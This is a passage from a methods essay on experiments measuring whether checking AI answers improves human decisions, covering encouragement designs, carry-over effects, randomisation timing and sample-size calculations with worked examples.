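| Independence | The push is unrelated to suspicion, skill and everything else that affects decisions | Researchers give the push to one class or office and not another |
| Relevance | The push changes how much people check | People ignore it |
| Exclusion | The push affects decisions only through checking | It makes people doubt the answer |
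| Monotonicity | The push never makes anyone check less | Some people find it annoying and stop checking |

Randomisation ensures independence, and researchers can test relevance by comparing how often the groups check. They can't confirm the other two assumptions from the checking rates and decisions alone. Exclusion can fail even with a harmless push to check if the data record only whether people checked. Someone who would have glanced at one page anyway may read three because of the push. Researchers would then wrongly attribute any benefit from the extra reading to people who started checking because of the push.

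The estimate also applies only to the trials where the push changed what people did. In the earlier example where a check reveals the truth half the time, a new interface raised checking from 56% to 76% and RSR from 60.4% to 66.3%. Dividing the rise in RSR by the rise in checking gives 29.5 points, which is the correct average benefit of the extra checks. The benefit was only 18.6 points on trials that people already checked, and would have averaged 25 points if they had checked every trial. The estimate is higher because the interface mostly added checks of answers people had believed, where a check helps more. A push that reached mainly suspicious people would give a lower ratio, even if the checks were just as good.

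Encouragement designs also need a lot of data, because the encouragement usually doesn't change whether people check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in RSR from 50% to 54%, researchers would need about 2,445 qualifying trials per group. If they could require checks in one group and block them in the other, and checking raised RSR by 20 points, they would need about 91 per group. Wu and colleagues warn that estimates become very imprecise when the encouragement produces little variation in the treatment.

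### When the push changes more than checking

A warning that "this answer may contain errors" encourages people to check, but it also gives them information about the answer. In the earlier example of a useless check, a warning made people more suspicious, which raised both checking, from 56% to 68%, and RSR, from 50% to 60%. A researcher who divided the 10-point rise in RSR by the 12-point rise in checking would conclude that a check adds 83 points to RSR, when it adds nothing.

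Suppose the same warning also raises the share of right-advice trials with high suspicion from 30% to 50%. Checking rises from 38% to 50%, and RAIR falls from 65% to 55%, so the ratio for RAIR is −83 points. The two ratios have opposite signs, in the same pattern as the comparison of checked and unchecked trials.

A fall in RAIR alongside a rise in RSR therefore suggests that the push affected suspicion directly, but people who search only for evidence that they were right can produce the same pattern. Exclusion can also fail without this pattern. For example, a useful hint about one particular answer, such as a note that a reference doesn't exist, could improve both measures without anyone checking.

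The uncertainty-display experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues shows how easily someone could misuse the ratio. For the baseline group and the group that saw uncertainty for each reasoning step, dividing the difference in accuracy by the difference in link clicks gives

$$\frac{0.657-0.646}{0.557-0.318}=\frac{0.011}{0.239}\approx0.046$$

or about 4.6 points of accuracy for each trial on which someone clicked a link. The researchers randomised the display, and it clearly changed how often people clicked. Even so, the number doesn't estimate the benefit of clicking.

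The diagram gave people information about the answer, so the exclusion restriction fails. Villavicencio and colleagues found that with the diagram, people also searched the web less and more often said they had relied on the AI (74.3% of trials, against 67.5%). Their average confidence in their own answers fell from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5. The true benefit of a click could be much larger than 4.6 points if the diagram made up for the missing clicks, or smaller or even negative if it misled people.

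The estimate is also too imprecise to be useful. Each group had only 384 trials. If the trials are independent, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −5.6 to 7.8 points. Dividing by 0.239 gives a range of about −24 to 33 points for the ratio. Because participants gave no first answers, nobody can calculate separate ratios for RSR and RAIR to look for the warning sign.

### Carry-over between trials

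Randomising single trials lets researchers compare each person with themselves, but what happens on one trial may affect the next. Someone who has to check three answers and finds two mistakes will probably trust the fourth answer less, whether or not they have to check it. In the forcing experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, each person used two designs, one after the other, so habits from the first could have affected how they used the second.

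Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, examine this problem for experiments that randomise whether people receive an algorithm's advice. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. They distinguish four effects, which apply just as well to required checks:

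- The immediate effect is the difference a check makes the first time someone has to do one.
- The habituation effect is the difference between having had to check every answer so far and having to check for the first time now.
- The global effect is the difference between always and never having to check, and equals the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The skilling effect is what remains when someone who has always had to check no longer does, compared with someone who never had to.

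Suppose that RSR is 50% without checks and that the first required check raises it by 10 points. People get better at searching with practice, so after a long run of required checks, each check adds 20 points. The immediate effect is 10 points and the global effect is 20. If researchers instead require checks on a random half of trials, people get half the practice. If improvement is proportional to practice, each check then adds about 15 points, so comparing trials with and without required checks gives neither the immediate nor the global effect.

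Carry-over can also affect the trials without checks. Suppose a check always adds 10 points to RSR, but people who have had to check everything also become warier, which adds another 10 points on every later trial. Always checking gives an RSR of 70%, compared with 50% for never checking. When half the trials require a check, the wariness adds about 5 points to every trial, whether or not it has a check. RSR is then 65% with a check and 55% without, so comparing the two kinds of trial shows only half of the 20-point difference. The added wariness may also lower RAIR, so a higher RSR isn't necessarily an improvement in judgement.

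Wang and Baiocchi show that randomising each decision gives a biased estimate of the global effect when outcomes steadily improve or worsen with the number of earlier treatments. They propose a "stepped double wedge" design instead. Some people always receive the treatment, some never do, some start at a randomly chosen point, and some stop at a randomly chosen point. At any given trial, comparing people who have just started the treatment with people who have never had it gives the immediate effect. Comparing people who have just stopped with people who have never had it gives the skilling effect.

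The design needs many people, because each comparison uses only some of them. With 20 trials, there are 40 patterns of starting and stopping, and one person per pattern would give very noisy estimates. A simpler precaution in an ordinary trial-randomised experiment is to test whether the previous trial's condition predicts the current decision. That condition was also random, so a clear difference would be evidence of carry-over, though finding no difference is less informative. Wang and Baiocchi describe an experiment on a judge's pretrial decisions in which such a test found no carry-over, but the researchers acknowledged that it may have lacked the power to detect any.

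### Why the first answer has to come before randomisation

RSR and RAIR depend on the person's first answer, so anything that affects first answers also changes which trials count toward these measures. Researchers should therefore record the first answer before they assign the condition, or at least before the person learns which condition they are in.

For example, suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions on which the AI is wrong. They know 40 of the answers and guess the other 60, getting 30 of those right. They keep 80% of the right answers they knew and 20% of their lucky guesses, so RSR is (32 + 6)/70, or 54%. Now suppose they know from the start that they will have to check every answer, so they think less before giving the first one. They work out only 20 answers and guess the other 80, getting 40 of those right. If the checks have no effect, people keep known and guessed answers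 at the same rates as before, but RSR still falls to (16 + 8)/60, or 40%. The checks appear harmful because lucky guesses make up a larger share of the right first answers.

Asking for a first answer is itself one of the forcing functions that Buçinca and colleagues tested, and people who have committed to an answer may resist advice more than people who see it straight away. If everyone gives a first answer, this doesn't bias the comparison between conditions, but the results may not apply to ordinary chatbot use, where people often ask because they have no answer yet.

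### A design that randomises single trials

An experiment could combine these precautions in the following order:

1. The person answers a question without help.
2. The AI's answer appears. The researchers have prepared a right and a wrong version, and choose one at random.
3. The person rates how likely the AI's answer is to be correct.
4. The software randomly decides whether the person must check the answer, can't check it, or is free to choose.
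5. The person gives a final answer.

The first answer, the AI's correctness and the suspicion rating all come before the condition, so the condition can't affect any of them on that trial. The researchers can estimate RSR and RAIR separately for each condition and compare the effect of a check at different levels of suspicion. If the AI contradicted every first answer, every trial would qualify, but the AI would be right exactly when the person had been wrong, so its correctness would no longer be random. People might also notice that it never agreed with them.

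The free condition shows which answers people would have chosen to check. The next table gives the results this design would produce in the earlier example, where a check reveals the truth half the time.

| Condition | RSR (AI wrong) | RAIR (AI right) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks blocked | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Free to check | 60.4% | 74.8% |
| Checks required | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| Share checked when free | 56% | 38% |

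Requiring checks instead of blocking them raises RSR by 25 points and RAIR by 17.5. In the free condition, people chose to check 56% of wrong-advice trials, and RSR was 10.4 points higher than in the blocked condition. The two conditions differ only on the checked trials, so checking raised RSR on those trials by 10.4/0.56, or 18.6 points. RSR was 14.6 points lower in the free condition than in the required condition. Those two differ only on the 44% of trials left unchecked, where a check would have added 14.6/0.44, or 33.2 points.

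The researchers can then calculate the bias in the naive comparison of checked and unchecked trials. In the free condition, RSR is 47.8 points higher on checked trials. Checking causes 18.6 of those points, and the other 29.2 are selection bias. On right-advice trials, checking has a real benefit of 25.8 points, but a selection bias of −26.7 points almost cancels it.

These calculations assume that a required check works as well as a voluntary one, and that blocking a check has no effect other than removing it. Researchers can partly test the first assumption on the most suspicious trials, where nearly everyone would choose to check. If people do much worse on those trials when checking is required than when it is optional, they are probably skimming the source during required checks.

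In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), free choice and random assignment gave different results. Participants planned events such as a camping trip or an office retreat. In the first study, 200 people could request a plan from an AI. Those who did became more confident in the AI, while those who declined became more confident in themselves. The second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive the AI's plan or not, and receiving it increased their confidence in both the AI and themselves. The first study alone might have suggested that taking the advice has no effect on people's confidence in themselves, or even lowers it.

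People who requested advice in the first study started with less confidence in themselves and more in the AI, so selection may explain the different pattern. But Colombatto and colleagues used separate groups of participants for the two studies, and the groups could also have differed in other ways. Randomising participants between free choice and assignment within one experiment avoids this problem.

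To detect a rise in RSR from 50% to 60% with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, the number of qualifying trials needed in each condition is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\times0.5+0.6\times0.4)}{(0.6-0.5)^2}\approx385$$

This is also roughly the difference between the blocked and free conditions in the example. Three conditions would need 1,155 wrong-advice trials with a right first answer. The invented person from the first section had eight such trials out of 40, so about 145 people like them would be enough. Making the AI wrong on half the questions, instead of 12 out of 40, would give about 13 such trials per person and reduce the number of people needed to 87. But it would also cut the trials that count towards RAIR from ten to about seven per person, and people would probably be more suspicious of an AI that was wrong so often.

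The calculation treats trials as independent, although trials from the same person tend to be alike. If researchers assigned each person to a single condition, and people's true RSRs had a standard deviation of 0.15, they would need about 79 people per condition instead of 49. Randomising trials within each person removes most of this increase, because steady differences between people affect all the conditions equally. Researchers would still need more people if checks helped some people more than others, or helped more on some questions than on others.

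Testing whether checks help more when suspicion is low would take about four times as many trials, or roughly 1,540 per condition. This assumes that half the trials are at each level of suspicion and that the benefit of checking differs by ten points between the two levels.
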